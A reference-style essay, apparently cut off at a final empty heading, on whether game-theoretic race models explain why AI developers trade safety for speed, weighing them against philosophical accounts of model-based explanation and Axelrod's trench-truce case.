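# Explanatory power of formal models of competition among AI developers

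## What the models claim and what would count as an explanation

A race model is a formal model of competition in which developers gain by being ahead and can trade safety for speed. A developer here is any company or state project that builds frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Researchers have written such models for over a decade. In an early one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team picks its level of safety once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is a later example. A common theme is that rivals may move faster, or take less care, than they would if they could decide together.

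A race model can be mathematically correct without explaining anything that developers do. Its assumptions can imply that players will be hurried and careless, even if those assumptions have little to do with why a real company hurried.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made the claim carefully in words, without a formal model. Responsible development takes money and time, because a company has to curate data, test the system, study its social effects and sometimes hold back a release. The time matters most when the first company to market gains an advantage, for instance by locking in users or securing scarce hardware and talent. A rival that skips the safety work reaches the market earlier, so each company has a reason to trim its own, even if all of them would prefer lower risk. This is a collective action problem, in which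 parties following their own interests all end up worse off.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may be worth little, because late entrants can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, not as a forecast. They also treat companies as though profit were their only motive, "even though we do not find this plausible". They therefore argue only that if being first brings an advantage, and little else restrains the companies, competition pushes them to be less careful.

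### Three facts that need different explanations

The claim that rivalry makes developers less careful can be about a single decision. Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of safety testing, a rival launches a new system, and the developer releases its own after four. The claim then means that the developer would have tested for longer if the rival had not launched.

It can also refer to a pattern across the industry, such as shorter testing when the leader is only slightly ahead. A model might get the pattern right and still be wrong about many of the individual decisions that make it up. Similarly, a rise in petrol prices can reduce driving overall without being the reason a particular family stayed at home.

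It can also refer to a future disaster that might result from a race. Nobody can measure that disaster or trace its causes, because it has not happened. A model can at most show how rivalry could lead to it and, given some assumptions, how likely it would be.

Anecdotes about hasty launches make a theorem about disaster seem better supported than it is. A developer could rush every launch for ten years without causing a catastrophe, and a developer with no close rival could cause one.

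### Two games with the same bad outcome

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome from one player's point of view. It includes everything the player cares about, so if a company dreads causing an accident, its payoffs reflect that. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice, though it need not be good for any player.

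Let developers A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between being careful and being fast. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by going fast (4 instead of 3 if B is careful, 2 instead of 1 if B is fast). The same holds for B. So in the only equilibrium both go fast and each gets 2, though each would get 3 if both were careful.

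Now swap the 3 and the 4, so that a developer likes shared caution better than winning alone by cutting corners. The result is an assurance game, which other writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A's best reply is to be careful too. If B is fast, A's best reply is to go fast, since being the only careful one yields just 1. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. If A believes that B will be careful with probability $p$, A's expected payoff is $4p + (1-p)$ from being careful and $3p + 2(1-p)$ from going fast, so being careful is better only when $p$ is above one half. Two developers that would both prefer for everyone to be careful can therefore end up going fast because neither trusts the other enough.

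The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game can both end with two developers going fast, so that outcome alone doesn't show which game they are in, but the remedies differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, a 1.5-point penalty for going fast, through a fine or liability for harm, makes care the best choice whatever the rival does. Giving each developer a reliable way to check on the other, without changing the payoffs, has no effect there, because a developer that knows its rival is being careful still gains a point by going fast. In the assurance game, the check is enough by itself if each developer trusts it and knows that the other does too.

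The fine also works in the assurance game, so if a government fined haste and developers slowed down, we still could not tell which game they had been playing. Credible verification with unchanged payoffs would let us tell, because it changes behaviour only in the assurance game.

Askell and colleagues argue that five conditions make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four concern payoffs: a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a large shared loss when nobody cooperates. The fifth is trust, which is a belief and has no effect on a company's best choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

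Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the real rivalry. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, maps races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) instead likens a race between states to a stag hunt. The race it considers is to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task. It starts from the premises of people who favour racing, that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. If so, a rival has reason to attack before the project succeeds. The state that built the system would also be threatened if it lost control of it, and even a controlled system would give the people in charge of it enough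 power at home to endanger a democracy. The paper concludes that mutual restraint is better for states than racing, that they race only if they expect others to, and that a verification regime can solve the problem.

The dispute is about whether the tables should rank winning alone as a state's best outcome or its second best. Neither work measures what any government or company prefers. A scenario in the benchmark stipulates the ranking, and Katzke and Futerman derive theirs from assumptions they say they do not argue for.

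Mutual haste is also consistent with games that pose no dilemma in a single round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which two unsafe players get 2 each per round and two safe players get 1 each. When an unsafe player faces a safe one, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. In a single round, unsafe play is better for each player and for the pair. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so joint safety is better once the chance of disaster exceeds 9/68, or about 13 per cent.

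Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found something similar in a model where players copy whoever does well. When the prize is near and unsafe developers work $s$ times as fast as safe ones, unsafe play leaves the players better off as a group if the probability of a setback is below $1 - 1/s$. But unsafe play spreads whenever that probability is below $1 - 1/(3s)$. With $s = 1.5$, the two thresholds are roughly 0.33 and 0.78. An industry in which everyone cuts corners could therefore face a setback risk of 0.2, where the model gives no reason to interfere, or 0.6, where all the players would gain from a rule that required them all to develop safely.

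Thresholds like these also yield comparative statics, which are statements of how the outcome changes when one input changes. If $s$ rises from 1.5 to 2, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.83, so unsafe play persists at somewhat higher risk. These predictions are far more useful for testing a model than the outcome alone, because rival models can predict the same outcome but different effects from changing an input.

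### Representing, describing and predicting

Some race models represent an argument. Katzke and Futerman call their analysis an internal critique. It accepts the premises of the case for racing and concludes from them that racing is unwise. This criticism can succeed even if no state has ever reasoned this way. A model can represent a situation or an argument without identifying what causes the outcome.

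Description also differs from explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species accurately without explaining how it came to look or behave as it does. A dated list of launches and shortened tests would likewise be indispensable as descriptive evidence, but it would not explain why developers made those choices.

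Prediction causes more confusion. The political scientist James Johnson has argued that formal models, like Aesop's fables, teach lessons, and that testing them is a mistake. On this view, the prisoner's dilemma teaches that people do not always work together in their common interest. *Models, Conceptual and Predictive* (2021), a reply to Johnson, treats much of the disagreement as verbal and distinguishes two senses of "prediction". A scientific prediction states what outcome to expect if certain preferences and rules hold. A forecast concerns a particular event and may be accurate without explaining anything. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes but cannot be used to forecast when the next one will strike. Similarly, a race model's failure to forecast next year's launches does not by itself show that it fails as an explanation.

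The conditional form makes these models hard to refute, though. When psychologists and economists had people play the prisoner's dilemma in laboratories, the subjects cooperated more than the model implied. Game theorists replied that the subjects must have had other preferences or misunderstood the game. That reply is logically sound, but it can be made every time, and a modeller could use it for any developer that declined to race. A race model supports a definite claim about a real company only when there is evidence of that company's preferences apart from the behaviour being explained. *Models, Conceptual and Predictive* warns that comparing outcomes alone can show that the world is consistent with a model, but not that the mechanism works as the model describes.

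### What would have been different

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation suits this problem well because it is based on what would happen if one thing were changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the account holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E only through C, and a randomised experiment is the standard example. To explain why E took the value it did, one needs a true generalisation linking C to E, the actual value of C, and the ability to work out how E would have changed had C been different. Such an explanation answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

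The requirement excludes irrelevant factors. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain why, since he would not have become pregnant without them either. The same reasoning applies to the invented developer that cut its testing from eight weeks to four. If it was running out of cash and would have released after four weeks anyway, the rival's launch does not explain the cut, however well a race model fits the dates.

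Explanations of this kind require a generalisation that keeps holding under some range of interventions, a property Woodward calls invariance. The generalisation does not have to be a universal law. For example, a spring's pull grows in proportion to its extension only until it is stretched too far. Similarly, a link between the number of rivals and the time spent on testing could hold among three or five companies but break down once a government takes over the leading project. Such a breakdown would limit the explanation without refuting it.

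The account is hard to apply to race models because it relies on interventions. Philosophers dispute what makes an intervention "possible", and in practice nobody can assign rivals to AI companies at random. Natural experiments tend to be confounded. For example, a competitor that leaves the market also releases engineers and computing capacity, so a change in the remaining developer's conduct may not come from weaker competition. Still, the account makes clear that the missing evidence would have to compare developers' conduct under more and less rivalry, with other things held steady.

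### How-possibly and how-actually

Many modellers would say they meant only to show how certain causes could produce an outcome, not to explain a real event. Philosophers call such an account a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation shows that those causes did produce the outcome in a real case.

Philosophers dispute what separates how-possibly from how-actually explanations, and Bokulich (2017) surveyed their views in *Models and Explanation*. William Dray introduced the idea of how-possibly explanation in the 1950s for history, where it can be enough to show that an event need not have caused surprise. Robert Brandon, writing about evolution, saw a continuum in which a how-possibly explanation contains speculative conditions and becomes a how-actually one as evidence for them accumulates. Carl Craver also required correct detail about the mechanism. Verreault-Julien (2018),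 in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, distinguished the two by whether they claim a possible explanation or an actual one, and treated models as evidence for either claim. This last view suits race models because the same game can support a modest claim now and a stronger one later, if evidence arrives from outside the model.

Craver's demand for detail seems mistaken. *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (Bokulich 2014) examines bands of vegetation in dry regions, which idealised simulations can reproduce closely. By Bokulich's account, the more abstractly scientists described the mechanism, the more easily they could establish that it was at work, while the detailed versions remained conjectures. Something similar probably holds for AI. Documents and interviews could support the claim that fear of falling behind shortened the testing. It is much harder to establish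 that the developers were at the equilibrium of a game with these four payoffs, and evidence for the looser claim does not carry over to the exact one.

*How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. It is easy to show that an AI race could end in disaster. A race model adds something when it shows how developers that all want to avoid the disaster could still end up there. *Elucidating and embedding* (2025) draws a different distinction, between specifying a possible process and placing the outcome in a wider space of constrained possibilities. The two tables above specify a possible process for mutual haste. The thresholds of Han and colleagues come closer to placing the outcome in a wider space, because they show which combinations of speed and risk would let unsafe play take over and which would make it die out.

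### The four questions

The tests below are this reference's own synthesis of the ideas above. They apply to any claim that a race model explains some fact about AI developers.

1. Is the fact to be explained real, and has anyone measured it?
2. Are the model's causes present in the real case?
3. Does the result depend on those causes and not on the model's idealisations?
4. Has evidence ruled out the rival explanations?

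A how-actually explanation requires a yes to all four questions. A how-possibly explanation doesn't require the measured fact, which can't exist yet for a future disaster, but it still requires an answer to the question about idealisations and some reason to think that its causes could be present.

The effect of competition on how careful developers are is hard to measure. Han and colleagues turned to a model partly because data on the AI race were hard to get. That is a good reason to explore possibilities, but it also means there was no measured pattern for the model to explain. Saying that competition makes a developer "less careful" also requires a baseline, which could be how careful the developer would have been alone or how careful all the developers would have chosen to be together. These baselines can differ, and neither can be found in a company's records.

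The causal explanation in a race model typically requires that developers gain from being ahead, can move faster by doing less on safety, and act on both facts. Any of these conditions can fail. The first-mover advantage may be small, as Askell and colleagues conceded, and there may be no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. They thought their analysis still applied without a finish line if several companies were close together and nobody's lead was entrenched, so the size of the gaps between developers is also worth checking.

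An idealisation is an assumption known to be false of the real case and made to keep a model simple or solvable. The two games above idealise by assuming two players, one choice each, no communication, and fixed, known payoffs. Some of these assumptions may be harmless, which modellers can test by replacing them and checking whether the result survives. Han and colleagues did this when they added more competitors and let setbacks affect other players as well as the careless one, and they reported that their main conclusions held. Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood an explanation can tolerate, but on most views a result does not explain rivalry if it disappears when a modeller changes an assumption made only for convenience.

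Rival explanations are the main concern in this field, because developers can take too little care for reasons unrelated to a race. Askell and colleagues list several. Customers may be unable to judge how safe a system is, so making it safer does not increase sales. Some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A company may misjudge its own system or be badly run. A monopolist could have all of these problems, so evidence that developers underinvest in safety does not by itself support a race model. Supporting one would also require evidence that developers take less care as competition tightens and more as it eases.

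## How unrealistic models are defended as explanations

Developers A and B in the two tables above have the same options and payoffs. Real AI developers differ in money, talent and research, and one of them is usually ahead. Every race model contains idealisations like this. Philosophers of economics have long argued about whether such a model can explain anything, and much of their disagreement is about what evidence it would need to do so.

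### The explanation paradox

In *The explanation paradox*, Reiss (2012) pointed out that people commonly believe that economic models are false, that they nevertheless explain, and that only true accounts explain. These three beliefs cannot all be right. Reiss examined the usual ways of giving one of them up, found that none worked, and concluded that the paradox was likely to stay.

His main example is a model by the economist Harold Hotelling, in which two shops choose where to stand on a street. Customers are spread evenly along the street and buy from the nearer shop. Each shop gains by moving towards the other, because it keeps the customers behind it and wins some of those in between, so both end up side by side in the middle. Many economists feel that this explains why competing shops cluster, or why rival parties offer similar platforms, even though real towns are not lines and real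 customers, unlike those in the model, buy less when prices rise.

The replies to Reiss differ in which belief they reject. Mäki, in *On a paradox of truth*, denies that such models have to be false, and Rol (2013) agrees in *Reply to Julian Reiss*. Sugden (2013), in *How fictional accounts can explain*, grants that the models are false but denies that only true accounts explain. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *It's Just a Feeling*, deny that the models explain.

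Mäki also complains that "explanatory" is ambiguous. A model might explain an event by itself or only contribute to an explanation. It might have done so already or only be a candidate for doing so. Or it might only feel explanatory to the people who use it. Someone who says a race model explains hasty launches could mean any of these.

The assumption that developers are identical is a useful test case because it is harmless in some situations and decisive in others. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the one point a developer gains by going fast is a two-point competitive benefit minus one point for the added risk of an accident. Now suppose A is so far ahead that speed brings it only half a point of benefit. Going fast would leave A half a point worse off, so A is careful, while B still goes fast. Treating two real companies as identical therefore does little damage if they are close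 to level, but it produces the wrong answer if one has a long lead.

### Isolating one cause

*MISSing the World* (Mäki 2009) likens a theoretical model to a laboratory experiment. An experimenter shields the apparatus from outside influences so that one cause can act alone, and a modeller does the same by making assumptions. For example, an astronomer may study the pull between the sun and one planet by assuming that the other planets exert no force. The assumption is deliberately false, but the resulting account of gravity can still be true. Some assumptions that seem to add something unreal also work by removing an influence. Assuming that everyone has perfect information, for instance, removes the need to search for it.

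Mäki asks which parts of a model are used to make claims about the world. The Phillips machine, a hydraulic model of an economy, represents flows of money by flows of water. The amount and speed of the water matter, but its wetness does not, so the fact that money isn't wet is no objection to the model. Modellers have to say which parts count, and Mäki calls this statement a commentary. He also distinguishes surrogate models, which people study to learn about something real, from substitute models, which people study without caring how they relate to it.

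Reiss objected that Hotelling's assumptions do not remove disturbances. Assuming that travel costs rise in proportion to distance, he said, does not remove the influence of travel costs. Mäki answered that it does remove influences such as congestion and the cost of loading. But Alexandrova and Northcott point out that Hotelling's prediction reverses if costs rise with the square of distance instead. The assumption of proportional costs therefore does more than remove disturbances.

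On Mäki's account, a model with identical developers could truthfully isolate the pressure from an equally strong rival. In the commentary, the modeller would have to say whether the differences between real developers are negligible or have been set aside to add later. If they are negligible, the evidence should show that unequal developers behave much as equal ones do. If they are to be added later, the model does not yet explain anything about unequal developers. Either way, there must also be evidence that real companies face this pressure.

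### Stable capacities

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has asked for evidence of a capacity, not just a single isolated effect. A capacity is a stable power to contribute to an outcome in many different settings. Aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, even though a loud noise may keep a headache going. Isolating a cause is worthwhile because we expect it to make the same kind of contribution when other causes are also present.

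In *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics* (2007), Cartwright argued that economic models often fail to reveal capacities because they are over-constrained. Economists have few general principles, and a conclusion rarely follows from those alone, so they add a lot of structure to make the mathematics work, such as the number of periods people live or the exact form of their preferences. The result may depend on this structure. If so, the model shows what a cause does in one peculiar arrangement and gives little reason to expect the same effect elsewhere.

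Alexandrova and Northcott think experience with auctions supports this worry. In models, open auctions help bidders learn from one another, so the goods go to those who value them most. But when some items are worth more together than apart, effects appear that the models did not include. Auction designers therefore do not trust the models the way a physicist trusts a thought experiment about frictionless motion.

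Rivalry can have a capacity to reduce care even though A, the leader with half a point to gain, stays careful. Rivalry still gives A a reason to hurry, but the risk of an accident outweighs it. A defender of capacities could therefore accept the example and look for evidence of this pressure, such as records of a leading developer considering shorter tests because of a rival and deciding against them. Cartwright's standard would require similar evidence from developers with different leads and different numbers of rivals, as well as a derivation of the result that does not assume the developers are identical.

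### Credible worlds

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) starts from two models that economists admire although neither author tested them. One is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, where only a car's owner knows how good it is. At a price $p$, owners offer only cars worth less than $p$ to them. Since quality is spread evenly, those cars are worth $p/2$ to their owners on average. Buyers value any car at one and a half times what its owner does, so they value an average car on offer at $3p/4$, less than the price. Nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If neither side knows the quality of individual cars, trade goes ahead.

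The other is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Coins of two kinds sit on an eight-by-eight board with some squares empty. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Sugden ran the model on a computer and confirmed that sharply divided neighbourhoods form even when the required fraction is low.

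Sugden says that Akerlof and Schelling proved results only about the imaginary places in their models. To apply those results to the real world, they need to argue that if a cause produces a pattern in the model, and both the cause and the pattern occur in reality, then there is reason to believe that the cause produces the pattern in reality too. This inference is inductive, and no theorem can establish it. Checking that the result survives changes to the model helps, but it shows only that the result holds in other models.

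The step would be safe if causes added together, as forces do in mechanics. John Stuart Mill thought social causes do, but Sugden finds his argument inadequate and bases the inference on the model's credibility instead. People who have seen segregated housing in Baltimore and Philadelphia expect it in Cleveland because they take the three cities to be the same kind of place. Sugden thinks Schelling's board can support a similar inference if we can regard it as a city that might have existed. He compares a good model to a realistic novel, in which the characters behave as real people do even though the events are invented. The model's assumptions should fit together and agree with what we know about real causes, but they need not match any particular place.

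Sugden saw this as a rival to Mäki's view. He argued that sealing off some of the forces at work in Norwich would not turn it into a checkerboard. Mäki replied that whether a model isolates depends on the finished model, not on how the modeller built it. Schelling invented his city, but it still excludes collective action, zoning and large differences in income. Mäki seems right that the two views are compatible, and the remaining difference is mainly about how to justify inferences from the model to the real world.

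A model with two identical developers easily passes Sugden's test, since two evenly matched companies could exist. To explain a real pattern of carelessness with it, the modeller would also need evidence that the carelessness occurs and that developers feel pressure from rivals. If the model is applied to a future disaster, the argument is a prediction and has less support.

Credibility rules out few explanations, though. Two identical developers could just as credibly neglect safety because their customers cannot judge it as because they are rivals. Alexandrova and Northcott add that a feeling of having understood something is unreliable evidence, and they cite studies suggesting that people who learn more game theory see more social situations as games. In his reply to Reiss, Sugden defended subjective judgements of similarity and argued that Reiss had wrongly assumed that science has objective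 criteria to replace them. Even if Sugden is right, two people whose judgements differ would need other evidence to settle whether rivalry caused a particular lapse.

### Irrelevant details and families of models

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), defend some very unrealistic models without relying on the models' resemblance to what they represent. One of their examples is a model of a fluid in which particles hop around a grid and collide according to a few simple rules. Real fluids don't work this way, but the model reproduces their large-scale flow correctly. Batterman and Rice argue that explaining this match requires showing why the many differences between the model and a real fluid don't affect the large-scale flow, and that listing the features they share does not do this. Physicists can show it with renormalisation, which averages over small-scale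 detail to reveal which details still matter at larger scales.

A race model would meet this standard if someone showed that the size, number and relative position of developers do not affect the pattern it is meant to explain. The example of the leader shows that relative position can affect whether both developers are hasty. Han and colleagues found that their main conclusions still held when they added competitors, which helps, but checking a few variants is much less than showing why a whole class of systems must behave alike. A broader pattern, such as some loss of care somewhere in the industry, might be less sensitive to such details, but we would also learn less from it about any particular developer.

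In *Understanding with Theoretical Models* (2014), Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat argue that a model like Schelling's is best understood as part of a family of related models, which together add to a menu of possible explanations. Before Schelling, an observer of a divided city might have inferred that its residents strongly disliked living together. After Schelling, mild preferences were also a possible explanation, so the observer needed more evidence to choose between them. This is progress even if strong dislike turns out to be the cause in that city.

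The assumption of identical developers is useful because it rules out the explanation that a bad outcome occurred because one developer was greedier or more reckless than the other. Two identical developers can reach a bad outcome even if both prefer mutual care to mutual haste. Adding a model with a leader and a laggard, and another in which customers cannot judge safety, gives an investigator more possible explanations to check. An explanation can be listed as possible without a measured pattern to support it, but choosing it as the actual explanation requires evidence against the others.

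### The trench truces

Alexandrova and Northcott think defenders give models too much credit. They see a model as a source of ideas, a template that a researcher fills in with knowledge of a particular case to produce a causal claim. In their view, it is this claim that explains the case, once it has passed tests of its own. Their example of success is auction design, where the designers drew on models but relied on hypotheses they had tested by experiment. The resulting auctions raised much more revenue.

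*Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) applies this view to the best-known use of the prisoner's dilemma to explain a historical event. During the First World War, soldiers on the Western Front often reached informal truces with the enemy. Some held their fire at mealtimes, for example, or treated certain areas as safe, although senior commanders wanted them to fight. Tony Ashworth documented these truces in a 1980 history based on letters, archives and interviews with veterans. In 1984, the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that the soldiers were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

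A review of Axelrod's book in The New York Review of Books describes the preferences this requires. Each side would most like to win, but prefers a stalemate with everyone alive to death or defeat. A side wins if it alone shoots, but if both shoot, most of them die and nobody wins. In a single encounter, shooting is therefore the better choice whatever the enemy does. But the same units faced each other for weeks, so each could punish the other's attacks. Axelrod's analysis drew on computer tournaments won by a strategy called Tit-for-Tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, so two players who both use it never stop cooperating.

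Much of the history fits the model. Soldiers answered breaches of a truce with limited retaliation, and they shot accurately at empty barns to show that they could do harm. Experienced men taught newcomers the local rules, so truces survived when units rotated. The most striking evidence is that the truces collapsed after headquarters began to order frequent raids on enemy trenches. Headquarters demanded prisoners or casualties as proof, so soldiers could not fake a raid, and each raid provoked another.

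Northcott and Alexandrova accept these details but find the account inadequate. Retaliation was usually about three times as strong as the original breach. Breaches were common, although two Tit-for-Tat players would never commit one, and soldiers had to find ways to calm things down afterwards. Axelrod acknowledged that truces also became rituals with a moral force of their own, which might have changed the payoffs. Above all, Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and Axelrod's model doesn't explain why most of the front had none. Ashworth found that truces occurred overwhelmingly between non-elite units, whose attitudes and incentives differed from those of elite ones.

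Other critics doubt that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman asked why shooting would be in a soldier's own interest. A post on the political science site Good Authority makes the same objection and notes that Joanne Gowa raised it in 1986. A victory may be good for an army, but a private who fires first may gain nothing and draw return fire. If so, holding fire was the safer choice, and explaining the truces doesn't require a theory of how cooperation overcomes temptation.

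This objection also weakens the evidence from the raids. Headquarters imposed them from outside, so they resemble the interventions that Woodward's account of explanation requires, but forced attacks would end a truce whether or not soldiers had been tempted to shoot. A better test would be to look at soldiers who could fire without fear of reprisal, perhaps because their unit was about to leave. They would have had a reason to shoot if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, but might have had none if Gelman is right.

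### Replies on behalf of the prisoner's dilemma

One could defend the Prisoner's Dilemma as an explanation of behaviour in the trenches by blaming the poor fit on Tit-for-Tat rather than on the game. Later simulations often favoured other strategies. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a retest with 195 strategies, in which many that had done well in Axelrod's tournaments failed against more varied opponents. A better strategy might fit the trenches more closely, but Northcott and Alexandrova observed in 2015 that nobody had reexamined the trenches using the improved theory, so this defence was untested.

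Some economists would say that the model does not describe what soldiers thought. On the revealed preference view, preferring one option to another just means choosing it when both are available. A model then relates choices to circumstances, for instance by implying that soldiers who cooperated in a repeated encounter would have shot in a single one. Northcott and Alexandrova answer that this would discard the fear and trust that Ashworth's explanation depends on. It also would not correct the model's mistaken predictions.

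One could also argue that historians should explain particular truces, while social science should look for knowledge that applies to many cases. *Models, Conceptual and Predictive* takes a position close to this, treating the prisoner's dilemma as a coarse description of a type of situation. Northcott and Alexandrova would welcome general models that explained many cases, but they say the prisoner's dilemma has a poor record. Even in biology, where theorists have studied the game intensively, they found reviewers who accepted only one clear natural example, in a virus. The trenches remained the standard illustration partly because there were so few others. They admit that their survey was not exhaustive, and a single case cannot show that the game never explains anything.

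The model might still have helped historians know what to look for. Northcott and Alexandrova doubt even this, because the soldiers already understood reciprocity. One soldier wrote a story in which British troops get out of making a raid by promising to bury a dead German decently in return for his body, which they can show to headquarters. Axelrod cited the soldiers' own words as evidence for his model, but his critics take them as evidence that nobody needed the model to discover the logic.

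This last argument proves less than it seems to. If soldiers held their fire because they expected retaliation, then one of the causes in Axelrod's model was at work, regardless of who noticed it first. That supports a limited explanation of why some truces lasted, but not the full prisoner's dilemma, which also requires a temptation to shoot. It also cannot explain why most of the front had no truces. In Mäki's terms, the model could contribute to an explanation without being an explanation itself.

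Similar evidence about AI developers would have the same double effect. Suppose an executive's message said that the company must release a system before its rival did. The message would support the claim that rivalry influenced the decision, but a historian could use it without any game theory. A model would add something if it correctly implied a fact the message did not reveal, such as how the decision would have changed had the rival been a year behind. A model with two identical developers cannot show this, because neither developer can be ahead in it. On Alexandrova and Northcott's account, an investigator would have to find out who made the decision, what they believed about the rival and what other pressures they faced. The investigator would also need to compare rushed releases with unhurried ones, as Ashworth compared sectors that had truces with those that did not.

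## Models in which each developer chooses its safety level once

In the best-known race model, developers differ in ability, so one can be ahead of another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the model in *Racing to the precipice*, a technical report (2013) followed by a journal version (2016).

### The leader's safety depends on its lead

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability $c$, with every value between 0 and $\mu$ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level $s$ once, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning team's $s$ is the probability that the project succeeds, and $1 - s$ is the probability that it causes a disaster.

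A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of $e = 0.4$, where a rival's win is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility, because a company that would lose its whole market to a successful rival has high enmity even if its staff admire the rival.

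We can read scores as time, with one unit being the time a team saves by dropping every precaution. If that time is six months, $\mu = 2$ means that differences in capability can put one team up to a year ahead of another.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and picks safety $s$. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the lead by being less careful, so its own safety must be below $s - \Delta$. Overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than $s - \Delta$ to it, while losing is worth $(1-e)s$. The laggard stays behind if

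$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)s, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it picks a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or 1 if $\Delta/e$ is larger than 1. In the example above, a leader that is three months ahead has $\Delta = 0.5$. With enmity at 1, it picks a safety level of 0.5 and runs a 50 per cent risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, it can choose complete safety without losing.

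The overall risk is an average over all the leads that chance might produce. With two teams, a lead of $\Delta$ has probability density $2(\mu - \Delta)/\mu^2$, so short leads are the most common. If $e$ is no greater than $\mu$, the probability of disaster is

$$\int_0^e \left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)\frac{2(\mu - \Delta)}{\mu^2}\,d\Delta = \frac{e}{\mu} - \frac{e^2}{3\mu^2}.$$

With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, this is $1/2 - 1/12$, or about 42 per cent. Halving enmity to 0.5 reduces it to about 23 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for any number of teams gives the same figures for two.

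A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because the only disadvantage of precautions in the model is falling behind rivals. Two teams that decided together would do the same. Rivalry therefore causes all of the risk in the model, but only because the model omits every other reason to take too little care.

### Which of its results survive

The formula $\Delta/e$ treats the leader as if it moved first and the laggard then decided whether to overtake. If both choose at the same time and ties go to the leader, there are other equilibria whenever enmity is below 1. Suppose the lead is 0.25 and enmity is 0.5. The leader picks 0.5 under the formula, but it is also an equilibrium for the leader to pick 0.25 and the laggard to pick 0. The leader would lose the race if it took any more care, and the laggard can't reduce its precautions any further.

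In the least safe of these equilibria, the leader's safety equals its lead regardless of enmity, so the risk with $\mu = 2$ stays at 42 per cent when enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. One reason to discount this equilibrium is that the laggard has picked a safety level at which winning would mean certain disaster. Still, whether lower enmity makes the race safer depends on which equilibrium the teams reach, whereas the leader's safety rises with its lead in both the safest and the least safe equilibrium.

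That second claim is the part of the model most likely to explain something about real developers. It implies that the leading developer takes more care when the next one is further behind. Armstrong and colleagues offer no data on whether this happens. If someone found the pattern, they would still need to show that leaders knew the size of their lead and cut precautions because it was small. A developer with a long lead may also have more money and a larger safety team, which could produce the same pattern without any strategic reasoning.

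The model is a good how-possibly explanation of a future disaster. It shows how teams that all rank disaster last, or joint last, can still make one likely. The causes it describes could plausibly exist in the real world, but some of its simplifications matter a great deal, such as the assumptions that the losing team's system is harmless and that the race ends when the first AI appears. Armstrong and his co-authors say that modellers could give teams different enmities, make their knowledge of capabilities imprecise or add a process that unfolds over time. They also make the reasonable suggestion that real teams might reach the equilibrium by each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others, though the model doesn't include those steps.

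### Racing towards something nobody wants

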